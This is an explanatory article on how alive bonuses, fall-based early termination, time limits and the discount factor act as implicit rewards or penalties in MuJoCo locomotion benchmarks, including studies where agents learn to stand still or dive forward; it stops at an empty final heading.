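# Alive bonuses, early termination and implicit rewards in continuous-control benchmarks

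## What are alive bonuses, falls and time limits in the benchmark tasks?

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Researchers usually compare algorithms for controlling moving bodies on five simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant", a humanoid and a two-dimensional "cheetah". Each robot is supposed to travel forward as fast as it can. In four of the five tasks, the robot also earns a fixed amount, called the *alive bonus*, for every moment it has not fallen, and the attempt ends as soon as it falls. All five tasks also end at a time limit. Only the bonus appears in the score formula, but all three rules affect which behaviour earns the most.

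### Hopper, one step at a time

Hopper is one of the tasks in Gymnasium, an open-source library that the Farama Foundation maintains and that holds the current versions of these tasks. It runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The foundation's *Hopper* documentation describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, connected by three hinges.

The *agent* is the learning program that controls this figure. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, it receives eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities. It then outputs three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the hinges. Each such cycle is a *step*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In this field the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training adjusts that network.

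After each step the simulator returns one number, the *reward*. In the current version, Hopper-v5, the formula is

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the three actions. The 1 is the alive bonus, which Gymnasium calls the "healthy reward", and Hopper gets it on every step on which its body is within a permitted range. Forward speed is the distance the torso moved during the step divided by 0.008 seconds, so it comes out in metres per second and turns negative when Hopper moves backward. The last term is a charge for effort, and it is tiny: full torque on all three hinges costs 0.003. A hopper that stands perfectly still therefore earns 1 per step and one that advances at 2 metres per second earns about 3. The reward drops below zero only when Hopper travels backward at roughly 1 metre per second or more.

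An *episode* is one attempt. It begins with the torso 1.25 metres up and a small random disturbance to the starting position and velocity, and it ends when Hopper falls or after 1,000 steps, which is eight simulated seconds. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and most papers report its average over many episodes. Hopper's official *reward threshold*, which Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* defines as the reward for "completing the environment", is 3,800. The alive bonus can supply at most 1,000 of that, so the other 2,800 has to come from movement. Over a full episode, that means averaging 2.8 metres per second and travelling about 22 metres.

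During training, most algorithms maximise a slightly different sum. They multiply each later reward once more by a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that is commonly 0.99 on these tasks. The discounted return from the first step is then

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 a hundred steps ahead counts for about 0.37, and an endless stream of 1s adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. In Hopper, a hundred steps last 0.8 seconds. Standing still for eight seconds therefore adds 1,000 to the return in a results table, but just under 100 to the discounted return that the algorithm maximises.

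The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from that state onward if it keeps its current policy. The exact value is unknown, so the algorithm learns an estimate of it alongside the policy. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) notes that popular algorithms differ mainly in whether they estimate the value of a state, as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) does, or the value of taking a particular action in a state, as DQN (Deep Q-Networks) and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) do. Both kinds of estimate concern the rest of the episode, so how the episode ends matters a good deal.

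### Falls and time limits end an episode differently

The simulator detects falls indirectly, by checking after each step whether certain quantities lie inside fixed ranges. If any of them does not, it declares Hopper "unhealthy" and ends the episode. Hopper's torso must stay higher than 0.7 metres and tilt by less than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) in either direction. The remaining position and velocity readings must stay between −100 and 100, which mostly guards against the simulation becoming unstable. A hopper that leans 12 degrees therefore counts as fallen, even if its foot is on the ground and a good push would bring it upright again. Ending an episode this way, before the time limit, is called *early termination*. Users can change the ranges and the size of the bonus, or switch early termination off.

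Towers and colleagues distinguish two ways an episode can end. *Termination* depends on the state the robot has reached, usually success or failure at the task, and a fall is the standard case in these tasks. *Truncation* comes from outside, when a time limit stops an episode that could have continued. OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, used one flag for both until Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* split it in two.

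Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that an agent can act forever, so it needs a way to represent termination. The usual device, as Towers and colleagues describe it, is an *absorbing state*, an imagined state that the agent enters at termination and never leaves, and in which every reward is zero. The value of whatever follows a fall is therefore exactly zero. Truncation at a time limit does not send the agent to an absorbing state, so the robot's final position keeps the value it would have had if the episode had continued.

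This difference affects training through *bootstrapping*, the use of the estimated value of the next state in place of rewards not yet observed. For an ordinary step, the algorithm compares its old estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Suppose a trained hopper earns 3.8 on every step, so that the value of any state along its run is about 380. If it tips over, the target for the last step is only 3.8. If it reaches step 1,000 upright, the target is 3.8 plus 0.99 times 380, or about 380, which is a hundred times larger even though the two endings look the same in a log of rewards.

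The robot also can't observe the time limit, since Hopper's eleven observations don't include a clock. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives this as one reason not to treat the cut-off as a real end state. Termination is the right label for tasks that do have a true end. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, a driver who would crash just after crossing it loses nothing. If it only truncates the episode, the driver should take the last corner as though the race continued, which is slightly slower but safer.

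### The other four tasks

Walker2d adds a second leg to Hopper and keeps the reward formula, with a bonus of 1 and the same small penalty for effort, now applied to six hinges. Its fall rule is much looser than Hopper's. According to Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, the torso may tilt by up to 1 radian (57 degrees) and must stay between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high.

Ant, a three-dimensional robot with four legs and eight hinges, also gets an alive bonus of 1 per step. The weight on the squared actions is 0.5 in Farama Foundation's *Ant*, five hundred times Hopper's, so full torque on every hinge incurs a penalty of 4 per step. Drawing each torque uniformly at random gives an average penalty of about 1.33 per step, which exceeds the alive bonus. A further penalty for hard contact with the ground is small because the simulator clips the forces first. The episode ends if the torso's height leaves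 the range from 0.2 to 1.0 metres or if any reading is no longer a finite number. Tilt is not checked, so an ant on its back still counts as healthy if its torso is high enough.

Humanoid has by far the largest bonus. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* sets it at 5 per step, with forward speed multiplied by 1.25, a weight of 0.1 on the squared actions and a small penalty for contact forces. The torso must stay at a height between 1.0 and 2.0 metres, and again the rule does not depend on its angle.

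HalfCheetah is an exception because it has no alive bonus and, according to Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, "never terminates". Its reward is forward speed minus 0.1 times the squared actions. A cheetah that flips over stays in the episode and can keep scraping along until step 1,000. Doing nothing earns zero reward, and thrashing without moving forward loses up to 0.6 per step.

| Task | Robot | Alive bonus per step | Episode terminates when | Time limit | Reward threshold |
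|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-v5 | 2D, one leg | 1 | torso at or below 0.7 m, tilt of 0.2 rad or more, or another reading outside ±100 | 1,000 steps (8 s) | 3,800 |
| Walker2d-v5 | 2D, two legs | 1 | torso height outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilt of 1 rad or more | 1,000 steps (8 s) | none |
| Ant-v5 | 3D, four legs | 1 | torso height outside 0.2–1.0 m, or a reading that is not finite | 1,000 steps (50 s) | 6,000 |
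| Humanoid-v5 | 3D, two legs and two arms | 5 | torso height outside 1.0–2.0 m | 1,000 steps (15 s) | none |
| HalfCheetah-v5 | 2D, two legs | none | never | 1,000 steps (50 s) | 4,800 |

The HalfCheetah threshold comes from *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation for EnvPool, a separate implementation that follows Gymnasium's. The figure is slightly uncertain, because EnvPool gives a threshold of 6,000 for Hopper, while Gymnasium gives 3,800.

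The bonuses are easiest to compare as speeds. In Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, staying up for one step earns the same reward as moving at 1 metre per second for that step. In Humanoid, it earns the same as moving at 4 metres per second, a decent running pace for a person. A humanoid that stands still for a whole episode scores nearly 5,000, compared with 1,000 for a motionless hopper and 0 for a motionless cheetah. Raw scores from different tasks are therefore a poor measure of how well the robots move.

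The thresholds don't help much with that either, because they don't measure gait. Brockman and colleagues (2016) wrote in *OpenAI Gym* that they chose them "in an ad-hoc way" for each task, for instance at 90% of what a very heavily trained agent can reach. They wanted to measure how quickly an algorithm learns by counting the episodes it needs to reach the threshold. Walker2d and Humanoid never received one, and OpenAI's *Leaderboard*, a wiki page that anyone can edit, calls both "unsolved" for that reason alone. Ant counts as solved at an average of 6,000 over 100 consecutive episodes.

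Raising the time limit can increase a score substantially. The same wiki's only Humanoid entry reports an average of 12,600, with a note that the user had raised the limit to 2,000 steps. The alive bonus alone can contribute 10,000 over 2,000 steps, compared with 5,000 under the standard limit. Without the note, a reader couldn't tell whether the score came from a faster humanoid or a longer episode.

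### Where the tasks came from

The Farama Foundation dates the robot models to around 2012 and acknowledges that they are "not realistic relative to actual robot systems". Several come from control research in which a computer plans movements using a known model of the body instead of learning by trial and error. Hopper and Walker2d go back to a paper by Erez, Tassa and Todorov on model predictive control, a method that keeps re-planning a short stretch of the future, and Humanoid to a paper by the same three researchers on trajectory optimisation. HalfCheetah and Ant come from learning research, the first from Wawrzyński's work on a cat-like running robot and the second from a paper by Schulman, Moritz, Levine, Jordan and Abbeel. OpenAI Gym gathered the tasks behind one common interface in 2016. Soon after, version 1 of the tasks raised the time limit to 1,000 steps and added the reward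 thresholds. Later versions changed the underlying simulator and let users change more settings. Gymnasium then replaced Gym, and its release 1.0.0 introduced the current version 5, which among other corrections stopped giving the bonus on steps where the robot is already unhealthy. The robot models have changed only slightly throughout, and the foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used them.

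Two other families of tasks use similar robots with different rules. The versions for Bullet, an open-source physics engine, keep both the alive bonus and the early stop, but the bonus turns negative on the step of the fall, so falling also brings a small one-time penalty. The DeepMind Control Suite, which runs on MuJoCo like Gym's tasks, has neither rule, so a robot that falls can get back up, and the episode continues until time runs out. Its walking and hopping tasks give a reward between 0 and 1 per step. This reward is a product of factors, one of which is being upright, so a robot lying flat gets almost no reward however fast it slides.

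## Why does ending an episode act like a reward or a fine?

When a fall ends the episode, the robot neither gains nor loses points from then on. This acts as a fine if each further step would have earned 1 point, and as a reward if each would have lost 0.1 points, even when the reward formula doesn't mention falling. The effect can be larger than the formula suggests. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, Hopper's bonus of 1 point per step changes the agent's choices exactly as much as a fine of 100 points for falling would.

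### A fall leads to a state that pays nothing

In the algebra, an absorbing state represents everything after a fall. An episode that lasted 50 steps becomes 50 rewards followed by endless zeros, so one formula for the return covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't.

The absorbing state adds only zeros to an episode's return, so it doesn't change the total. But those zeros matter when an agent compares a behaviour that ends in a fall with one that doesn't, because each zero replaces the reward the robot would have received on that step if it had stayed up.

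When an algorithm drops the next state's estimated value from its target at termination, it in effect sets every later reward to zero. This creates an absorbing state even if the programmer did not intend one.

### Adding the same amount to every reward

Take a task whose episodes never end, and add a constant b to every reward. The discounted return grows by

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ)

If an episode never ends, an alive bonus of b = 1 per step with γ = 0.99 adds b/(1 − γ) = 100 to the discounted return of every behaviour, so the best behaviour stays the best. HalfCheetah, the one robot in the benchmark that cannot end an episode by falling, is close to this case. Adding an alive bonus of 1 per step to it would raise published scores, which are undiscounted sums over 1,000 steps, by 1,000 without changing the best way to run.

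Now let the robot fall. Suppose it stays up for T steps and falls on the next one. It collects the extra b only T times, so its return grows by

b + γb + … + γ^(T−1)b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

This amount depends on T, which depends on what the robot does. The table shows the amount for Hopper's bonus of 1 at γ = 0.99, discounted to the start of the episode.

| Steps before the fall | Simulated time | Discounted sum of bonuses | Shortfall against never falling |
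|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 s | 9.6 | 90.4 |
| 50 | 0.4 s | 39.5 | 60.5 |
| 100 | 0.8 s | 63.4 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 s | 86.6 | 13.4 |
| 500 | 4 s | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| never | | 100 | 0 |

At the first step, a fall four seconds away barely lowers the agent's discounted return. But the agent chooses again at every step, and by step 490 the same fall is ten steps away and lowers the return by about 90.

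Suppose one invented hopper moves at 1 metre per second and never falls, while another lunges forward at 2.5 metres per second and falls after 80 steps (0.64 seconds). At γ = 0.99, ignoring the tiny effort penalty and any reward on the falling step, the steady hopper earns 100 from movement and the lunging hopper earns 2.5 × 55.2, or 138. Lunging therefore earns more without a bonus. An alive bonus of 1 per step adds 100 to the steady hopper's total but only 55 to the lunging hopper's, so steady hopping earns more, by 200 to 193. The ranking switches at a bonus of about 0.85 per step. If the bonus continued after a fall, both hoppers would gain 100 and lunging would still earn more, by 238 to 200.

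When the moment of the fall is uncertain, the formula still holds with γ^T replaced by its average over the possible outcomes. The bonus affects a choice between behaviours only if they differ in when, or how often, the robot falls. For example, a hopper that could run without any risk of falling would collect the same bonus by running as by standing still.

### A bonus for staying up equals a fine for falling

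Splitting the last formula in two gives

b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T × b/(1 − γ)

The term b/(1 − γ) is the value of an endless stream of bonuses. It is the same for every behaviour, so it doesn't affect any choice. The rest is a loss of b/(1 − γ) at the step of the fall, discounted like any other reward at that step. An alive bonus of b therefore leads to the same choices as a terminal penalty of b/(1 − γ) with no bonus.

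At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, which each have a bonus of 1, and 500 for Humanoid, which has a bonus of 5. The equivalence holds for the two invented hoppers. Without the bonus, a penalty of 100 after 80 steps lowers the lunging hopper's return by 45, from 138 to 93, while the steady hopper's return stays at 100. The gap is about 7 points, as it was with the bonus.

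Another way to see this is to subtract b from every reward, including the zeros that the absorbing state gives after a fall. The ranking of policies doesn't change, because the constant now applies to every step forever. An upright robot then earns no bonus, and a fallen one loses b on every step. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula, in which an absorbing state with reward r* per step adds γr*/(1 − γ) to the last reward. With r* = −1 and γ = 0.99, this is −99. The equivalent fine is 99 in versions of Hopper before version 5, where the robot still collects the bonus on the step on which it falls, and 100 in version 5, where it doesn't.

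The size of the fine depends on γ, which belongs to the learning algorithm and not to the task:

| Discount factor γ | Equivalent fine, bonus of 1 | Equivalent fine, bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.998 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The effective fine for falling in Hopper depends on the discount factor γ, even if the environment code stays the same. An explicit terminal penalty stays the same size whatever γ is, so an alive bonus and a penalty that match at one discount factor won't match at another.

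Papers report undiscounted scores, in which the penalty for a fall depends on how many steps remain. Under a limit of 1,000 steps, a hopper that falls after 300 steps misses 700 points of alive bonus, and one that falls after 990 steps misses 10. A late fall therefore barely lowers the published score, even though the training algorithm treats it as a loss of about 100 points when it happens.

The bonus is also only part of the reward an agent loses by falling. A trained hopper that falls gives up about 380, of which 100 is bonus and 280 is reward for forward speed. Early in training the robot hardly moves, so the bonus makes up nearly all of the lost reward. The bonus therefore encourages caution most strongly, relative to the other rewards, before the agent has learned how much reward it can earn by running.

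An alive bonus and the equivalent terminal penalty make the same behaviour optimal, but an algorithm may not learn equally well from both. The bonus gives it a small signal on every step, while the penalty gives it one large signal at rare moments. Starting values also matter, because a value estimate near zero is far too low for a hopper that collects bonuses for ever but about right for one that earns none. On a related problem, Kostrikov and colleagues found that adding the whole value of the absorbing state to the last reward was "much less stable" than letting the algorithm learn that value step by step. Their rewards were learned and kept changing, so the result may not carry over to a fixed penalty, but it shows that theoretically equivalent rewards can train an algorithm differently.

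### The time limit must not count as a fall

All of this assumes that only a fall leads to the absorbing state. For tasks with no natural end, Pardo et al. (2018) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm should keep bootstrapping when an episode reaches its time limit, so that the value estimate for a hopper still upright at step 1,000 includes the bonuses it would have gone on to earn.

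If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the hopper loses its future alive bonuses at the limit even if it has not fallen. The alive bonus then acts as a fine of 100 for reaching the time limit as well as for falling. An explicit penalty for falling would apply only to falls, so the two are no longer equivalent. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is worth about 0.004 points at the start of a 1,000-step episode and about 90 points ten steps before the limit. A robot that does not observe the time cannot tell these situations apart.

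### When falling is the best option

The same arithmetic works against the designer when rewards are negative. Suppose every step costs p whatever the robot does, and nothing better is reachable. Continuing for ever then has a value of −p/(1 − γ). Falling stops the payments. If the task charges a terminal penalty K for it, then waiting n steps before falling has the value

−p(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) − γ^n K = −p/(1 − γ) + γ^n × (p/(1 − γ) − K)

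Only the last part depends on n. If K is smaller than p/(1 − γ), the bracket is positive and the value is highest when γ^n is largest, at n = 0, so the robot should fall immediately. If K is larger, the bracket is negative and every delay helps, so the robot should never fall. Staying up for a while and then falling is never the best plan, because the cost per step is constant and the robot therefore faces the same choice at every step.

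If a robot loses 0.1 reward per step, staying up is better than falling only when the terminal penalty exceeds 0.1/0.01 = 10 at γ = 0.99, or 0.1/0.002 = 50 at γ = 0.998. (If the robot also loses 0.1 on the falling step, the thresholds are 9.9 and 49.9.) With a terminal penalty of 20, the robot does better to stay up at γ = 0.99 but to fall at once at γ = 0.998. A researcher who raises γ so that the agent plans further ahead can thus make falling the best choice without changing the reward function.

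Designers add penalties for effort, hard contact or jerky movement to make motion look reasonable, and these can make the reward per step negative. In Ant, random thrashing loses about 0.33 per step even after the alive bonus, so an ant that could do nothing else would have a value of about −33 at γ = 0.99. Ending the episode would be better, since Ant has no terminal penalty and the value would be 0. But the ant can also stop applying torque and collect 1 point per step, which is better still. Ending the episode is therefore worthwhile only if nothing better is reachable. An agent that has learned to stand has no reason to do it, while one that hasn't yet found anything better than thrashing may.

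The bonus and the penalty fit into a single condition. Let r be the best steady reward per step that the robot can reach, leaving out the bonus. Staying up beats falling when

r + b + (1 − γ)K > 0

A terminal penalty of K is therefore equivalent to a bonus of (1 − γ)K on every step. A penalty of 100 equals a bonus of 1 point per step at γ = 0.99 but only 0.2 at γ = 0.998. The condition applies when every step gives the same reward. If costs vary from state to state, a designer who wants a guarantee has to set the penalty for the worst case, which requires a much larger penalty than the average cost would suggest.

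When designers want a robot to get out of a maze quickly, they commonly give it a reward of −1 per step until it finds the exit. A fall that ends the episode also stops the penalties, so the same reward can encourage falling. Imitation methods that learn their own rewards can accidentally encourage the agent to end episodes early if those rewards are always negative, or to prolong them if the rewards are always positive.

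### Pole balancing as a bonus and as a fine

Designers could choose between a bonus and a fine long before these robots existed. In the pole-balancing task, a standard teaching example, an agent pushes a cart along a track to keep a hinged pole from tipping over. An attempt fails when the pole leans past a set angle or the cart runs off the track, and a reset then returns the pole to upright.

Textbooks write the reward for pole balancing in two ways. In the episodic version, the agent gets +1 for every step without failure, and the episode ends at a failure, so the undiscounted return is the number of steps survived. In the continuing version, the agent gets 0 on ordinary steps and −1 at each failure, after which the pole starts upright again and the discounted return keeps accumulating. If the next failure is K steps away, it contributes roughly −γ^K to that return. In both versions, the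 agent earns the most by keeping the pole up as long as possible.

The two versions nevertheless penalize failure by very different amounts. If the +1 version also uses a discount of 0.99, its return for a failure after K steps is 100 − 100γ^K, which amounts to a penalty of 100. The penalty in the continuing version is 1. The episodic penalty is larger because failure forfeits every later bonus, while in the continuing version the agent gets a fresh pole on the next step. If the reward contains nothing else, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, since the agent's only goal is to avoid failure. It does matter when the reward also includes forward speed. Suppose a fallen hopper lost 1 point, stood upright again on the next step and kept accumulating reward. The lunging hopper could then lunge, fall and lunge again, for a total of nearly 250 against the steady hopper's 100.

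### Why extra rewards must vanish at the end

Work on *reward shaping* led to the same formula by a different route. Shaping means adding extra rewards to speed up learning, such as a small reward for progress towards a goal. The agent may collect these rewards and neglect the task. Early users found that an agent would repeatedly return to a rewarding spot if there was no penalty for leaving it.

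Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, credits Ng, Harada and Russell with showing in 1999 that one form of extra reward avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its *potential*, and pays the agent γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) on each step. Moving to a better state earns points and moving back loses them, so going round in circles gains nothing. Over an episode of N steps, almost every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Grześ adds them up:

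shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The agent cannot influence the starting state, so the last term does not affect its choices. It does influence where the episode ends, so the remaining term, the potential of the final state, can affect them.

His example has two possible endings. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without shaping, the second ending is better. With shaping, the endings score 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first scores higher for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the scores are 990 and about 110.

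The remedy is to set the potential to zero at whichever state an episode stops. On the last step, an agent that climbed through rising potentials then loses all the shaping reward it gained on the way. A state that ends one episode keeps its ordinary potential in any episode that passes through it. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the leftover potential one state back. According to Grześ, Ng, Harada and Russell dealt with the shaping reward for actions taken *in* a goal state, where the agent never acts, but the problem arises on the step *into* that state, because the reward for that step includes the goal state's potential.

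An alive bonus is a special case of this kind of shaping. If every state has the same potential, −b/(1 − γ), the extra reward on each step is exactly b. For Hopper, that potential is −100. To leave the agent's choices unchanged, the potential would have to be zero after a fall, so the step into the fall would give an extra reward of +100, making up for all the bonuses the robot misses by falling. Hopper doesn't give this reward, which leaves the term γ^N × (−100), the fine derived above.

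Grześ also counts a stop after a fixed number of steps as an ending, so the potential must be zero there too. This is correct if nothing follows the stop. But when an algorithm bootstraps at the time limit, shaping has already lowered the learned value of the last state by exactly that state's potential, which cancels the term left over from the shaping rewards. Setting the potential to zero there would then introduce a distortion.

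### Agents that seek or avoid death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines how the sign of the rewards matters in an extreme case, the death of the agent. The agent is AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a general intelligence that can learn any environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run AIXI itself. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues treat the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent observes nothing more, which they define as death.

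If an agent's model assigns its possible futures probabilities that sum to less than one, the agent provably values every plan exactly as it would in a world where the missing probability leads to an inescapable death-state with zero reward. Nobody chose that zero. It follows from the missing probability, much as robot-training code implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after termination when it drops the estimate of future reward.

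Their main results concern an agent that already knows the true rules of its world. If rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death, provided some other action has a nonzero value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both results follow from death being worth exactly 0, which is less than any positive value and more than any negative one. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] subtracts 1 from every reward except death's, so death changes from the worst outcome to the best. In a standard set-up, subtracting a constant makes no difference. To restore that property here, the designer would have to include the death-state in the model and shift its reward along with the others.

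The theorems cover death that is certain and immediate, and they reveal little about risky plans. The lunging hopper earned only positive rewards, yet without a bonus, lunging and then falling still earned more than hopping steadily. The theorems also don't settle cases in which rewards can be positive or negative, as in Hopper and Ant. In those cases, whether falling is better than continuing depends on how much the robot can earn by staying up. Martin and colleagues warn that agents simple enough to build may behave differently from their idealised ones. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, since a highly capable AI would then have a reason to destroy itself, but they acknowledge that an agent with that motive would itself be dangerous.

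AIXI can never learn from its own death, because it makes no observations afterwards. Each risk it survives makes it more confident that the world is safe, even if the world is dangerous. A simulated hopper, by contrast, restarts after every fall. Its algorithm can train on thousands of falls, so it has ample data to learn that no further reward follows a fall.

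## When does an agent learn to stand still, and when to fall?

Suppose a Hopper agent could do only three things. It could stand still for all 1,000 steps. It could lunge forward at 1.5 metres per second and fall after 60 steps, having travelled 0.7 metres in about half a second. Or it could hop for all 1,000 steps at 2.8 metres per second, the average speed needed to reach the official reward threshold. The table gives the undiscounted return of each behaviour for three sizes of alive bonus, ignoring the tiny effort penalty.

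| Behaviour | No bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing for 1,000 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Lunging for 60 steps, then falling | 90 | 150 | 390 |
| Hopping for 1,000 steps | 2,800 | 3,800 | 7,800 |

Hopping earns the most in every column. It always beats standing by 2,800, because both keep the robot up for the whole episode and so collect the same bonus. No alive bonus, however large, makes standing or lunging the best choice here.

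Both can still trap a learner. A training algorithm starts with a robot that can barely move and improves its policy through small changes, so it can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a behaviour that no small change improves although a quite different behaviour would earn more. A larger bonus makes it harder to escape from standing still. Without a bonus, a beginner that hops at 2.8 metres per second but soon falls earns more than a standing robot from its first hop. With a bonus of 1, it earns 3.8 per step and has to stay up for 264 steps, about two seconds, to match a robot that stands still for the whole episode. With a bonus of 5, it has to stay up for 642 steps, about five seconds. A real beginner is slower and would need even longer.

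Discounting can change which of the two traps scores higher. At γ = 0.99, counted from the first step, standing is worth 0, 100 or 500 under the three bonuses, the lunge 68, 113 or 294, and hopping 280, 380 or 780. With Hopper's actual bonus of 1, the lunge therefore scores slightly higher than standing, whereas standing scores far higher without discounting. Standing overtakes this lunge at a bonus of about 0.1 without discounting and about 1.24 with it. An algorithm that compares undiscounted episode totals is thus more likely to produce a motionless robot, while one that discounts may still produce a diving one at the same bonus. Diving does occur at a bonus of 1. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) used the Hopper from rllab, another benchmark library, which has the same bonus, and gave "diving forward" as an example of the local optima that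 the agent must avoid.

### Three bonuses for the Bullet walker

In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained the two-legged walker from the Bullet tasks with an alive bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, leaving the rest of the task unchanged. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds, using TD3 (Twin Delayed DDPG), which, like SAC, learns the value of taking an action in a state. With their discount factor of 0.99, the three bonuses are equivalent to penalties of about 0, 100 and 500 for falling.

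Every policy was tested without the alive bonus. If the bonus had been included, a walker trained with a bonus of 5 could have scored up to 5,000 for staying upright, and the comparison would have shown little about walking.

The default bonus of 1 gave by far the best test scores. Without a bonus, the agent had too much difficulty discovering a basic walking gait and ended up in a local optimum that Reda and colleagues describe as falling forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance and never took a step. The same two failures appeared in the Hopper example.

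Three bonus values are too few to locate the ends of the workable range. The switch to standing could happen at a bonus of 1.5 or at 4.5. The range presumably also depends on the other reward terms, since Bullet's reward penalizes the walker for effort, collisions and pushing its joints towards their limits, and the weights on those penalties were set with a bonus of 1 in place. Reda and colleagues caution that they tried only one algorithm, on fairly simple robots.

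A large constant can also harm learning without changing any incentive. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in MuJoCo tasks that have no final step, and subtracted it again before scoring. The constant doesn't change the best behaviour in such tasks, yet almost every pairing of task and algorithm failed catastrophically. The likely reason is that the value estimates must rise to around 10,000 (at γ = 0.99), while the differences between good and bad actions stay as small as before. This could have contributed to the failure at a bonus of 5, but the incentive is the better explanation, because 5 is a twentieth of 100 and the incentive alone would lead a walker to balance without stepping.

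### Standing is easier when the policy sets joint angles

In the MuJoCo and Bullet tasks, the policy normally sets the torque at each joint. Much work in animation and robotics has the policy choose a target angle for each joint instead, and a simple controller then works out the torque:

torque = k₁ × (target angle − current angle) − k₂ × angular velocity

The designer sets the two constants by hand. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second damps the movement.

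Reda and colleagues found that learning with target angles got stuck more easily than learning with torques. A walker that controls torques has to keep correcting itself to stay upright. With target angles, the policy can collect the alive bonus by outputting the same numbers on every step while the controllers hold the legs in a fixed posture. The learner finds this simple policy early. The two-legged walker was affected the most of the Bullet robots.

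For the walker, they got round the problem by changing how episodes start. Each joint normally starts within 0.1 radians of its neutral position. For the first 180,000 steps of training, they drew the starting angles from a wider range, 30% of each joint's limits, and then returned to the normal start. One fixed posture probably can't keep the robot upright from so many different starting poses, so the agent has to learn to move its legs first. For the other robots, they doubled the random noise added to the actions during training. Neither change alters the reward, which suggests that a bonus of 1 can suit one way of driving the joints and be too large for another.

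### A humanoid that scores 5,000 without taking a step

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, encountered the standing robot while using a very different algorithm. Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), uses no neural network. Each torque is a weighted sum of the robot's observations, and all the weights start at zero. In each round, the algorithm picks a set of random changes to the weights, runs one episode with each change added and one with it subtracted, and then moves the weights in the directions that gave higher total reward. The update uses only the undiscounted sum of each episode's rewards.

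With the standard rewards, ARS found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues call these policies likely local optima. They explain that an agent learning to walk has to explore movements that make it fall, and each early fall loses it the alive bonus for the remaining steps.

The problem was most visible on Humanoid, where an agent earns nearly 5,000 per episode just by standing. Mania and colleagues point out that it earns more than 5,000 if it topples forward at the very end. This undermined a common way of comparing algorithms, by how many episodes each needed to reach a certain score. One group had set that score at 2,500 for Humanoid and another at 5,280, and Mania and colleagues considered neither a meaningful measure of locomotion.

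These scores require little walking. Humanoid earns 1.25 times its forward speed on each step of 0.015 seconds, or about 83 points per metre. Leaving aside the penalties for effort and contact, a humanoid reaches 2,500 by standing for 7.5 seconds, and 5,280 by staying up for the full 15 seconds and drifting forward 3.4 metres. Mania and colleagues instead used a threshold of 6,000, as an earlier group had. Reaching it takes at least 12 metres of travel, or 0.8 metres per second, which is a slow walk. Their best policies scored above 11,500, which implies more than 5 metres per second.

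Mania et al. subtracted the alive bonus from the reward while training robots with augmented random search (ARS), then restored it for the final evaluation so that their published scores used the same formula as everyone else's. This kept ARS from settling on standing still, but other local optima remained. Across a hundred random seeds, some humanoids learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or travel in a swirling motion.

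Mania and colleagues guess that the designers included the alive bonus to help *stochastic* policies, which pick each action partly at random, as PPO's do. The randomness keeps shaking the robot, so it can't freeze in place, and a reward for staying up helps it survive the noise. ARS policies are deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same torques, and nothing disturbs the robot once it has found a stable posture.

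The guess is plausible, but Mania and colleagues did not test it, and the Bullet experiment is partial evidence against it. That experiment used TD3, which trains a deterministic policy but adds random noise to its actions while collecting experience. The walker still learned to stand still with a bonus of 5, so some noise does not prevent this when the bonus is large enough.

### Why the same bonus helps one algorithm and hinders another

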